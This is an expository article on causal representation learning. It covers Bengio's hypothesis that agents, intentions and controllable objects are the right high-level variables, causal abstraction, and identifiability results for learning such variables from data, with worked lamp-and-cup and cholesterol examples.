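# Learning causal high-level variables from data: agents, intentions and controllable objects

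## The hypothesis and the causal ideas it rests on

Causal representation learning is the part of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as the pixels of an image, the things a person would mention when explaining what happened and why. Classical causal inference starts with variables that somebody has already chosen. An epidemiologist, for example, might start with a table of smoking, age and blood pressure, and ask which affects which. Camera images don't come with such variables. In 2019 and 2020, Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, hypothesized that the missing variables should be agents, their intentions, and the objects they can control. A learned network would connect these variables to the raw data, and their meanings would stay the same when that data changed.

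### One table, two descriptions

A camera films a table with a lamp and a cup on it. A person sits behind the table and reaches for the cup. At ordinary high-definition resolution, each frame has about two million pixels with three colour values each, or roughly six million numbers. These numbers are low-level data, which the system receives directly. Someone in the room would need only three facts: whether the lamp is on, where the cup is, and what the person wants. Such facts are high-level variables, quantities that summarise low-level data and can be part of a compact causal account of the world.

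Changing one high-level variable can change many pixels or, at first, none. When the lamp goes off, nearly all six million numbers in the image change. When the cup slides a little, some thousands of pixels change. When the goal changes, every pixel may stay the same for a second or two, until the arm does something else. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of a finger that moves and a cube that moves with it. Two positions change in the causal description, while many pixels change in the image. They add that a new camera view or new lighting can change every pixel at once.

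Two functions connect the descriptions. The decoder, or mixing function, maps high-level variables to low-level data. Here it is the physics of light and lens, which turns the lamp, cup and person into a frame. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where X is the image and the S's are the causal variables. An encoder is a learned function in the opposite direction, from the frame to values for the lamp, the cup and the goal. The assumption that an encoder can recover the goal is generous, because a single image does not show a wish the person has not yet acted on.

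### A causal model of the table

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term by an assignment Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), and Uᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. In the standard version, no variable causes itself, either directly or through other variables.

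For the table, let L be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Let W be 1 when the person wants the cup and 0 otherwise, and let C be the distance in centimetres the cup has moved towards the person. A model with invented numbers could be as follows.

- L := U₁, where U₁ is 1 half of the time.
- W := U₂, where U₂ is 1 a fifth of the time.
- C := 30 × W × max(L, U₃), where U₃ is 1 half of the time.

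The last line covers three cases. A person who wants the cup and can see it pulls it 30 centimetres closer. A person who wants it but is in the dark finds it only half the time. A person who does not want the cup leaves it alone. Each line is a mechanism, the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes.

On these numbers the cup moves in 15% of cases. An observer who learns that it has moved should raise the probability that the lamp is on from a half to two thirds, because the cup moves more often when the lamp is on. But if a visitor drags the cup over, regardless of the lamp and what the person wants, the moved cup carries no information about the lamp, and the probability stays at a half. The visitor has performed an intervention, a change imposed on one variable or its mechanism while the other mechanisms stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues call this a hard intervention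 because it replaces the whole third line with C := 30. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but still lets the variable vary.

If a thirstier person took the chair, that would be a soft intervention on W. Suppose W is now 1 in 60% of cases. Only one line of the model has changed, but the change also produces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the probabilities that govern the training data and those that govern later data. The shift looks large in the statistics. The cup now moves in 45% of cases instead of 15%, and the probability that the person wants the cup, given that it has not moved, rises from about 6% to about 27%.

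The number of factors that change depends on how the joint distribution is factorized. Along the causal arrows, it is P(L) × P(W) × P(C | L, W), and the new person alters only the middle factor. The same distribution can be written starting from the effect, as P(C) × P(W | C) × P(L | W, C), and then two of the three factors change. Schölkopf and colleagues build on this asymmetry. They assume that mechanisms are autonomous, so that changing one leaves the others alone, and derive from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small distribution changes usually alter only one or a few mechanisms. In their example, Austria and Switzerland differ in how many weather stations stand at each altitude, but the rule that gives temperature from altitude should be about the same in both countries. The reverse rule, which infers altitude from temperature, need not carry over from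 one country to the other.

Variables can be statistically dependent even when their mechanisms are autonomous. In the model above, the lamp and the cup are correlated, though the lamp's mechanism is unrelated to the cup's. Goyal and Bengio (2020) make this point in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* when criticizing earlier methods that searched for mutually independent factors. They observe that tables and chairs tend to appear together, so a learner that required independent variables would have trouble representing either.

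### What Bengio proposed

Bengio set out the hypothesis in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 11 December 2019. The talk borrowed psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and habitual, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Bengio argued that deep learning had mastered something like System 1 but lacked System 2, which people use in unfamiliar situations. A slide near the end lists five hypotheses about System 2 thinking. One is "Semantic variables are causal: agents, intentions, controllable objects". Another is "Meaning (e.g. grounded by an encoder) is stable & robust wrt changes in distribution".

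Both ideas appeared in Bengio's earlier work. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposed an assumption for learning "high-level concepts of the kind we manipulate with language", in which attention picks out a few elements at a time from a larger pool. The abstract of another of his talks, *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition* (Microsoft), makes the link to control. It describes a learner that looks for aspects of the world it can change one at a time, and suggests that this search leads naturally to objects (which one can control), agents (which control objects) and the self.

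Bengio kept the two lines in later talks and expanded the list around them. *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (Bengio, 2020) lists six hypotheses. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Bengio, 2020), a lecture from that November, lists seven and renames them "inductive priors", meaning assumptions that a designer builds into a learner before it sees data. The slides state that semantic variables *are* causal, but *Priors for Semantic Variables* (Bengio, 2020) claims only that they "often have a causal role", and Goyal and Bengio also write "often". The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't specify how often semantic variables have a causal role.

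Bengio calls a concept "grounded" when it gets its meaning from its ties to perception and action, and not merely from its ties to other words. Goyal and Bengio say that a learning agent would need a causal model of the high-level variables, an observation model that relates those variables to sensor data, and an intervention model that relates muscle or motor commands to changes in particular variables. In the table example, the intervention model would connect a certain sequence of arm movements with "the cup moves". The agent would also need a policy that generates goals, which Goyal and Bengio equate with intentions to intervene in a particular way. Elsewhere in the same paper they treat intentions as future actions, which is a looser notion. In the November 2020 lecture, Bengio describes intentions as "goal-conditioned policies", which are rules for choosing actions given a goal.

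### The argument from language

Goyal and Bengio chose these variables mainly because people have words for them. The subject of a sentence is typically an agent, something that makes things happen, and the object is typically a thing that agents control. Verbs name actions, and other words name properties of agents, objects and actions, including time and place. In "She moved the cup", "she" is the agent, "moved" is the action and "the cup" is the controllable object.

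They find a further hint in how much a short sentence can predict. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables but predicts a lot about where the ball will be. They argue that pixels allow no comparable rules, since one pixel is hard to predict from three others. This is too strong, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and three neighbours often give a decent guess at a fourth. But such a rule only relates nearby pixels, and it doesn't help predict where the cup will be in two seconds, whereas knowing the person's goal does.

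Changes are also easy to describe in words. For example, "Somebody switched off the lamp" accounts for six million altered numbers. When a change has no short description, people tend to coin a word for it. Goyal and Bengio take this as a strong clue that most changes start at one or a few high-level variables or mechanisms. They also give a physical reason why this holds for actions. An action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect very little, and its other effects follow from those direct ones.

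This evidence is suggestive but rather indirect, because it concerns how people talk, and people have human hands, eyes and purposes. Bengio's November 2020 lecture describes the controllable aspects of the world as "agent-specific & subjective", so a learner with wheels and a gripper might do better with a different vocabulary. Having a name also doesn't make a variable high-level. Goyal and Bengio concede that one can name a single pixel or an L-shaped edge, and that people cannot put into words much of what they know, such as how to ride a bicycle. I think the argument only suggests where to start looking.

 

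The argument for stable meanings is closer to engineering. If the encoder's output for "cup position" drifted, everything that uses it would have to change too, so Goyal and Bengio want the encoder to change as little as possible. They treat interventions as changes to high-level variables, not to the encoder. When the visitor drags the cup, its position changes, but the mapping from pixels to position stays the same. They also note that features in the early visual cortex seem very stable throughout life. In the paper, they write that the encoder "should ideally be highly stable", while the slide has "is". The paper's wording describes a design goal, which a given network may not meet.

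### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis contains three claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

One claim is that agents, intentions and controllable objects are the right variables, meaning that a compact causal model over them exists and works. In the table example, this claim would fail if W, the person's goal, had no effect on what they grab. If the person grabs whatever is within reach out of habit, for instance, a model without a goal would predict what happens to the cup just as well. The next section explains what a variable must do to count as high-level and causal.

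Another is that an encoder can learn these variables from low-level data. Even if L, W and C are exactly right, a network may learn two outputs that each mix lamp and cup, such as L + C/30 and L − C/30, and a matching decoder can redraw every frame from them without error. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would rule out such mixtures.

The remaining claim is that the variables keep their meanings when the distribution changes. An encoder might give a cup's position correctly in every training frame by relying on the cup's shadow, which works because the lamp has always stood on the left. If somebody moves the lamp to the right, the encoder's output no longer means "cup position", even though the network hasn't changed.

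Experiments often test only one of these claims. When researchers program a lamp and a cup into a simulator and then show that an encoder recovers them, they support the learning claim, at least for that simulator. They do not test the choice of variables, because they chose the variables themselves. A high score on new frames from the same room also provides little evidence of stability, because the lamp is in the same position on the left.

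### From hypothesis to research programme

The learning claim grew into a research field called causal representation learning, the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Schölkopf and colleagues, including Goyal and Bengio, named this task in a 2021 paper. They saw it as missing because research on causality mostly takes the variables as given, while deep learning extracts variables from raw data without regard to what happens under intervention. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) credits them with coining the term, though Bengio had given a lecture with the same title as their paper in November 2020.

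They also sketched how a system might do it. An encoder compresses the image into the noise terms U₁, …, Uₙ. The structural assignments turn these into causal variables, as in the three lines for the table, and a decoder redraws the image. Training brings the redrawn image closer to the original. But if the network isn't given the assignments and has to learn them together with the decoder, the two can merge into one function in which the causal graph can no longer be identified. Good reconstruction alone is therefore little evidence that the network has learned the causal structure. They suggest using causal assumptions as a further constraint, by favouring representations in which mechanisms stay the same across problems, or in which an action changes only a few of them.

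*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the current form of the requirement, which is that changing one learned factor should correspond to changing one underlying causal factor, and the effects should spread according to the causal structure. An encoder for the table would meet this requirement if changing its "lamp" output had the same effects as switching the lamp, including the fumbling in the dark, and changing its "cup" output did not affect the lamp. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that the field has since produced many results on when such recovery is possible.

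The programme was narrower than the hypothesis because its worked example is a finger and a cube, and intentions play little part in it. It was also more cautious. Schölkopf and colleagues accepted that fully recovering the causal variables may often be unrealistic, and that an encoder might instead learn only variables that support the causal statements a particular task needs. The variables a learner can extract, and how finely it can divide them, depend on the shifts and interventions in its data. For example, if a camera has filmed the table only with the lamp on, its footage gives an encoder no basis for learning a lamp variable.

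## What makes a variable high-level and causal

In the table model, the mixtures L + C/30 and L − C/30 carry the same information as the lamp variable L and the cup variable C. So if L and C are better variables, the reason can't be that they reveal more about the scene. Goyal and Bengio propose four properties of good variables: people can name them, they depend on one another in few but strong ways, their mechanisms are independent, and most distribution shifts alter few of those mechanisms. Philosophers of causal inference add that setting a variable to a given value should have a definite effect, but none of these five properties is enough on its own.

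### Names

Goyal and Bengio call nameability perhaps the most influential of their assumptions. They reason that people handle high-level variables in conscious thought, and can usually report conscious thoughts in words. They don't require one word per variable, since one language may use a phrase where another has a word. A learner wouldn't need human labels either, as long as its top-level variables had a simple relationship to the sentences people use in the same situation.

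But pixels and edges have names too, as Goyal and Bengio concede, and they conclude that nameable variables can occur at any level of processing. Lacking a name doesn't count against a variable either, since someone has to notice a variable before naming it. A name is decent evidence that people have found a variable useful for something, but not necessarily for predicting the effects of an intervention. Total cholesterol, for example, appears on laboratory reports but can be a poor guide to what a treatment will do.

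### Few but strong dependencies

A factor graph represents a joint probability distribution as a product of factors, each involving only some of the variables. In the table model, one factor links the cup to the lamp and the person's goal, and two more give the probabilities of the lamp and the goal by themselves. Goyal and Bengio claim that the graph is sparse for variables people can talk about, with factors that often involve two variables and rarely many more. They want causal factors to mark which variables are causes and which are effects, but they allow loops in the graph, noting that voltage and current can each cause the other at equilibrium.

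The dependencies between high-level causal variables should be sparse and strong, and they also have to support the predictions somebody wants to make, such as where a cup will go. Sparsity and strength alone don't rule out pixels, because a graph that links each pixel only to its immediate neighbours has both.

### Why independence is the wrong test

Many earlier methods for "disentangling" data, which means giving each underlying factor its own output, assumed that the factors were statistically independent rather than having a few dependencies. Goyal and Bengio reject this assumption because things like tables and chairs tend to appear together, and Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about forks and knives.

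A learner that searched for independent variables could settle on a pair that makes the effects of actions awkward to describe. Suppose that of 100 rooms, 40 have both a table and chairs, 40 have neither, 10 have only a table and 10 have only chairs. Tables and chairs are far from independent, since independence would put both in only 25 rooms. Now replace "has chairs" with "matches", which is true when a room has both or neither. Rooms with tables match 80% of the time, and so do rooms without them, so "has a table" and "matches" are independent. Together they also contain all the original information. But carrying chairs into a room now makes "matches" true if there is a table and false if there isn't, and removing a table changes both variables at once.

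The noise terms of a structural causal model are an even purer example. In the table model, U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent by definition, and together they determine the lamp, the goal and the cup. But no setting of them moves the cup when the person doesn't want it, so they cannot represent the visitor who drags it across the table. Goyal and Bengio mention converting variables to independent noise in this way, but object that doing so loses the properties they care about, such as causal variables that correspond to words.

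They also cite a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained against a second network that tries to spot fakes. The top-level variables of these generators are independent by construction and generally can't be described in a word or short phrase, while many units in slightly lower layers can. This fits the argument, though the study covers only one family of networks.

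### Independent mechanisms

Goyal and Bengio replace independent variables with independent mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues define in two senses. Mechanisms are independent in influence if changing one doesn't change the others, and independent in information if knowing some of them reveals nothing about another. The second sense can be made exact by writing each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are then independent if compressing their strings together saves no space compared with compressing them separately.

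Taken literally, the requirement that mechanisms carry no information about each other fails for two balls rolling across the same floor. They obey the same laws, so anyone who knows how one ball bounces knows how the other does, and the descriptions of their two mechanisms compress to little more than the length of one. Goyal and Bengio propose reorganizing the knowledge whenever one mechanism is informative about another. A learner would store the shared laws once, as general rules with open slots, and apply them to each ball. One of their examples of such a rule is that any hungry human looks for food.

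Independence in the influence sense can fail when something in the system learns. If the lamp stays broken for a month, the person will learn where the cup stands and stop fumbling for it, so a change to the lamp's mechanism will have altered the cup's. Adding a variable for what the person has learned would restore independence, though the simple model works without it over a minute or so. Such cases are to be expected, since agents are among the variables Bengio wants.

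### Shifts that touch few mechanisms

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis relies on mechanisms being independent in the influence sense, meaning that changing one does not change the others. Schölkopf and colleagues state the hypothesis cautiously, saying that small changes "tend to" appear in a sparse way and should "usually" not affect all factors at once.

The hypothesis is most plausible for interventions. Goyal and Bengio give the example of somebody locking a few doors in a labyrinth, a small change that may completely alter the best route. They contrast this with shifts that occur because a learner reaches an unfamiliar part of the world, as when a person moves to another country. The language, the money and the side of the road people drive on may then all change at once. A "country" variable would make the shift sparse again, but it would need arrows to all of those things. A learner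 could make any shift sparse by adding such a variable, so a method that rewards sparse shifts should also penalize arrows. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* describes a common penalty, the sum of the absolute weights of the arrows in the learned graph. In its experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, the benefit of causal constraints depended strongly on the training task used with them.

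Whether a shift is sparse also depends on who or what causes it. Peter Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* describes two particles on a line that stay where they are unless something moves them. The pair can be described by the two positions or by their sum and difference. Pushing one particle changes only one position but changes both the sum and the difference. Sliding a tray that holds both particles changes both positions and their sum but not their difference. The starting positions in the example are independent and follow the same bell curve, which makes the sum and difference independent too, so the starting statistics give no reason to prefer either description. More generally, Spirtes argues that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set. The better description for an agent depends on whether it pushes single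 particles or slides the tray, which is one reason to tie variables to what an agent can control.

### Interventions with a definite effect

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets, without knowing that there are two kinds of cholesterol. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Suppose one diet leaves a patient with 50 units of HDL and 150 of LDL, while another leaves the patient with 80 and 120. Both bring total cholesterol to 200, but the second gives more HDL and less LDL. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

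They work through two hypothetical versions with coarser values. The percentages below are the probabilities of heart disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In version 1, setting total cholesterol to medium produces a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on the method used. The population's overall rate is about 48% on these numbers, so the same instruction could lower or raise the risk. A randomized trial wouldn't expose the problem, because it would yield one figure for whichever diet or drug the experimenters used, with no sign that another method would have given a different one.

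However, observational data can contain a clue. Spirtes and Scheines include another disease that HDL causes and that doesn't affect the heart. Among people with medium total cholesterol in version 1, about 36% of those with this disease also have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. If total cholesterol were all that mattered to the heart, the two rates would be the same.

In version 2, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so setting total cholesterol has a definite effect on that risk. It still has no definite effect on the other disease, which depends on how much of the total is HDL. A variable can therefore be well defined for one effect and ambiguous for another.

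Version 2 looks like a coincidence to anyone who knows about HDL and LDL, because two different mixtures happen to carry the same risk. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume causal faithfulness, which means that every statistical independence comes from the structure of the causal graph rather than from a numerical coincidence. That assumption rules out version 2, so Spirtes and Scheines relax it. A search for high-level variables depends on such coincidences being common. For example, vast numbers of molecular arrangements give a gas the same temperature, and in a given container they produce practically the same pressure.

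### Matching a coarse model to a detailed one

Causal feature learning, a method developed by Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, groups low-level states that have the same effects and treats each group as one value of a high-level variable. In version 2, grouping the four mixtures by their effect on the heart gives three groups: low, medium and high total cholesterol. In version 1, all four mixtures have different risks, so they stay separate. If we also group by the effect on the HDL disease, they stay separate in version 2 too.

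Causal abstraction is a condition on whole models. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, restate the version that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses two translations. A state map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and an intervention map ω turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. For every allowed intervention i, the models must satisfy

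P_coarse under ω(i) = τ(P_detailed under i).

Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention and applying it to the coarse model.

In version 2, the detailed model contains HDL, LDL and heart disease, and the coarse model contains total cholesterol and heart disease. The intervention i sets HDL to high and LDL to low.

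- In the detailed model, i gives a 30% risk of heart disease. The state map then replaces the two cholesterol values with their total, leaving a medium total and a 30% risk.
- The intervention map turns i into "set total cholesterol to medium". The coarse model must also give a 30% risk.

Setting HDL to low and LDL to high leads to the same coarse intervention and the same 30%, so the models still match. The other two mixtures cause no conflict. With no intervention, the coarse model must also reproduce the natural frequencies of total cholesterol, which are 48% low, 44% medium and 8% high. In version 1, the two medium mixtures would require the coarse model to give both 10% and 80% for the same intervention, which is impossible. That conflict would disappear if nobody could produce the first mixture deliberately, so the set of allowed interventions is part of the definition.

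Beckers and Halpern argued in 2019 that this condition can be too weak, because a convenient choice of probabilities may hide differences in the mechanisms. Suppose that in version 2 the two medium mixtures each make a different 30% of the population ill. Total cholesterol still meets the condition because the averages match. But a clinic that mostly treats people sensitive to the first mixture would see very different results from the two diets. Beckers and Halpern's stricter condition, uniform transformation, requires that for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions, some distribution for the coarse model makes the two models match. Total cholesterol would not meet this stricter condition.

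### One correct set of variables, or several

Goyal and Bengio hope that a causal perspective will help define "the right set of variables", which assumes that there is a single right set. Spirtes gives this view some support by arguing that translating a causal system into the "wrong" variables can make causal inference much harder, even when the translation loses no information. The mixtures L + C/30 and L − C/30 are wrong in this sense because switching the lamp or moving the cup changes both of them, when each of these ordinary actions should affect only one variable.

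Schölkopf and colleagues, who include Goyal and Bengio, write more pragmatically elsewhere that the appropriate level of detail depends on the tasks, the possible interventions and what is already known about the domain. They also suggest that a causal model may be incomplete until someone specifies which interventions it allows. An object can be one variable or several, depending on the level of detail. The person at the table can treat the cup as one object with one position, but a potter attaching the handle needs at least two positions, one for the handle and one for the body.

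The cholesterol example favours the pragmatic view, but it doesn't make the choice of variables arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the allowed interventions and the effects that matter, whether a coarse model matches is a question of fact. In version 1, total cholesterol gives the wrong answer. More than one model can still match. In version 2, someone who cares only about the heart can use total cholesterol for simplicity or the separate HDL and LDL levels for detail. Bengio's claim about agents, intentions and controllable objects is therefore hard to test until someone specifies which interventions and effects it is supposed to cover.

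### Learning a coarse model from measurements

In much work on causal abstraction, an expert proposes a coarse model and then checks it. Saulus and colleagues instead ask when a learner could learn such a model from low-level measurements. They study systems in which every influence of one measured variable on another passes through a smaller set of hidden factors. For example, if ten genes each affect the same ten other genes, a direct graph has 100 arrows, but a graph with a single hidden factor between the two groups has only 20.

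The model over the factors can be proved to be a causal abstraction of the model over the measurements, in Beckers and Halpern's stricter sense. The state map computes each factor from the measurements that feed into it. Fixing a measurement changes the mechanism of each factor it feeds into, because that input is now constant. The proof assumes that no noise enters the factors directly, so each factor is fully determined by its inputs.

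A learner also has to find the factors. An earlier result by Lopez and colleagues shows that the data often determine the graph over the measurements, given faithfulness, some other standard assumptions, and at least two inputs for each factor. That graph doesn't yet determine the factors, because one could split a factor in two without changing anything measurable. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has "anchors", meaning at least one measurement that is an input to that factor alone and at least one that receives input from that factor alone. An anchor's connections match those of its factor, so one can read the factors from the graph. The set of factors and their connections is then unique except for the order in which one lists the factors.

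The factors' values are less certain, because any one-to-one relabelling of them fits the measurements equally well if the rest of the model compensates. When each factor is a linear function of its inputs, only its scale and starting point remain undetermined. So this class of systems has something close to one correct set of coarse variables, at least once the number of factors is fixed.

The experiments are encouraging but not decisive. Saulus and colleagues simulated systems that contained anchors and gave the learner the true number of factors. They scored the results with the mean correlation coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the learned variables match the true ones after the best pairing. The average was 0.83 across 13 set-ups in which at least one kind of mechanism was linear. However, randomly mixed versions of the factors still scored about 0.58 to 0.70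 in the cases they tabulate, so this result is less impressive than it looks. When both kinds of mechanism were nonlinear, the score fell to 0.63, as the theory predicts, because a correlation measures only linear agreement. Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on small neural networks, where one factor tracked a concept they expected to find.

These results suit genes or neurons, which act on one another, better than they suit camera recordings. The lamp, the cup and the person cause the pixels, but the pixels don't affect the scene. Painting over the cup in a recorded frame, for example, doesn't move the real cup. Since a pixel cannot influence a factor such as the cup's position, the theorem's anchors cannot exist here. A learner that only watches the footage has to infer the causes from the pixels.

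## Why passive observation does not determine the variables

Passive observation here means separate frames in no particular order, all from one distribution, with no record of actions or changes. If a camera filmed the table for a thousand years, a learner could work out from the frames how probable every possible frame is. It might still be unable to determine whether the frames come from a lamp and a cup or from two mixtures of them, because a different decoder can turn the mixtures into the same frames.

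### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. Now suppose a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads when the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. The settings μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 10, σ = 20 therefore produce the same distribution of tosses, and a better estimation method wouldn't help distinguish them.

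When the unknowns are hidden variables and a decoder, researchers usually accept a few ambiguities. The order of the variables is arbitrary. So are scale and sign, since a decoder can work equally well with the cup's distance in centimetres or inches, towards the person or away. If the decoder can be nonlinear, it can also work with the cube of the distance. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* writes the usual requirement as

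Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)),

where the Z's are the learned variables, the Z*'s are the true ones, π reorders them, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. L + C/30 and L − C/30 fail this test because each depends on both the lamp and the cup. A weaker requirement allows mixing within blocks, so that the cup's two coordinates on the table may mix with each other but not with the lamp.

### A worked example

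Give the lamp a dimmer, and let z₁ be its brightness and z₂ the cup's position, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The pair (u, v) keeps all the information in (z₁, z₂), since z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2. Both u and v have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are also jointly normal, zero covariance implies that they are independent. So u and v are independent standard normal variables, like z₁ and z₂, and the two pairs have the same distribution.

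If a decoder G draws frames from z₁ and z₂, another decoder can convert u and v back to z₁ and z₂ and then apply G. Both models give every frame the same probability, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. The same argument works for axes at any other angle, so there are infinitely many equally good models.

Now suppose someone starts using the dimmer more freely, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4.

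| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of z₁ | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of z₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of u | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of v | 1 | 2.5 |
| Covariance of u and v | 0 | 1.5 |

The cloud has stretched into an ellipse whose long axis lies along z₁. The variances of u and v are now (4 + 1)/2, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2. In the true coordinates only the variance of z₁ has changed, while in u and v both variances and the covariance have changed. A learner designed to favor sparse changes would therefore choose z₁ and z₂, up to order and sign.

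This inference depends on the preference for sparse changes. The data would fit equally well if u and v were the real variables and one event had altered both and linked them. The change must also affect the two variances unequally. If both rose to 4, the cloud would grow but stay round, and the axes would remain undetermined.

### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Normal distributions are an unusually bad case. If z₁ and z₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, and u and v are no longer independent: u reaches its maximum of √2 only when z₁ and z₂ are both 1, which forces v to be 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such dependencies. When the decoder is linear and invertible, and at most one of the independent variables is normal, passive data determine the variables up to order, scale and sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to work by Darmois and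 Skitovich in the 1950s.

A camera is a nonlinear decoder, because moving a cup doesn't change each pixel by a fixed amount per centimetre. With nonlinear decoders, independence is no longer a useful clue. A 1952 construction by Darmois shows why. It keeps the brightness of one pixel and replaces the brightness of a second with its percentile among frames with the same first-pixel value. Whatever the first pixel's value, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are independent of it. Together, the first pixel and the percentile still determine both original values. A learner that looked only for independence could therefore accept a raw pixel as one of the hidden causes.

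Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalized the result in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showing that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also found that for two variables, the solution is unique up to a rotation under the strong restriction that the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, and some further assumptions.

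Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem. For any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every output depend on every input almost everywhere. A learner that sees only images generated from the variables can't tell the original variables from these scrambled ones.

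This can happen with the uniform square. We can convert each variable to a standard normal one using its percentile, rotate as before, and convert back. If the lamp is at its 84th percentile and the cup at its 50th, the normal values are about 1 and 0. Rotation gives about 0.7 and 0.7, so both new variables are at about their 76th percentile. Dimming the lamp to its 50th percentile moves both new variables to their 50th. The new variables are again independent and uniform, so we can no longer use the square shape to tell them from the original variables.

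Causal variables are often dependent. This theorem doesn't cover that case, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold. When variables are dependent, a learner must also find the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the hidden variables and the decoder, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph. Suppose A and B are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.6. The models B := 0.6A + noise and A := 0.6B + noise, each with noise variance 0.64, give the same distribution. So even a learner with the right variables might be unable to determine which causes which.

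### The 12,000-model experiment

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods worked in practice despite the theorem. They used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, with a penalty that pushes those numbers towards independent normal variables. That distribution is the one that made the axes undetermined in the worked example.

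They compared six methods that add to or modify this penalty, each at six strengths, on seven data sets of simple images with known factors. They trained every combination with 50 random seeds, which set random choices such as a network's starting weights. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same basic architecture.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with poor settings could beat one with good settings by chance.

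Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognize the good runs, and so reduce the role of luck, without labels for the true factors. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not consistently show which runs were good. The researchers also tried choosing settings on a data set with labels and reusing them in new runs. On the same data set with a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials. On a different data set, they did so in 59.3%.

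*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. But these results cover methods from the late 2010s on toy-like images, so they are weak evidence about newer methods that use different data or assumptions.

Later work added some of the missing information. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributed the earlier failures to using the same prior distribution for the hidden variables in every case. Letting that distribution depend on something else the learner observes, such as a time period or a class label, can make the variables identifiable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gave one of the first positive results for a fully unsupervised setting, using assumptions such as sparsity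 in how the hidden variables affect the observations. Other theorems use video, paired observations or interventions. So passive data can be enough if we know that a suitable assumption about the decoder is true, but the data don't show whether it is.

### Can architecture and training settle the matter?

One objection is that the architecture and training of real networks favour some of the models that fit the data over others, and the decoder for "lamp" and "cup" may well be simpler than one for their mixtures. If so, a network might find the right variables even though, by the theorem, the data alone don't determine them.

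A method's inductive bias can lead it to the right variables, as Locatello and colleagues explicitly allow. But the bias has to favour a narrow set of solutions that match the process that produced the data. In their experiment, the bias often did not even favour a narrow set, since the same method and settings gave very different results with different random seeds.

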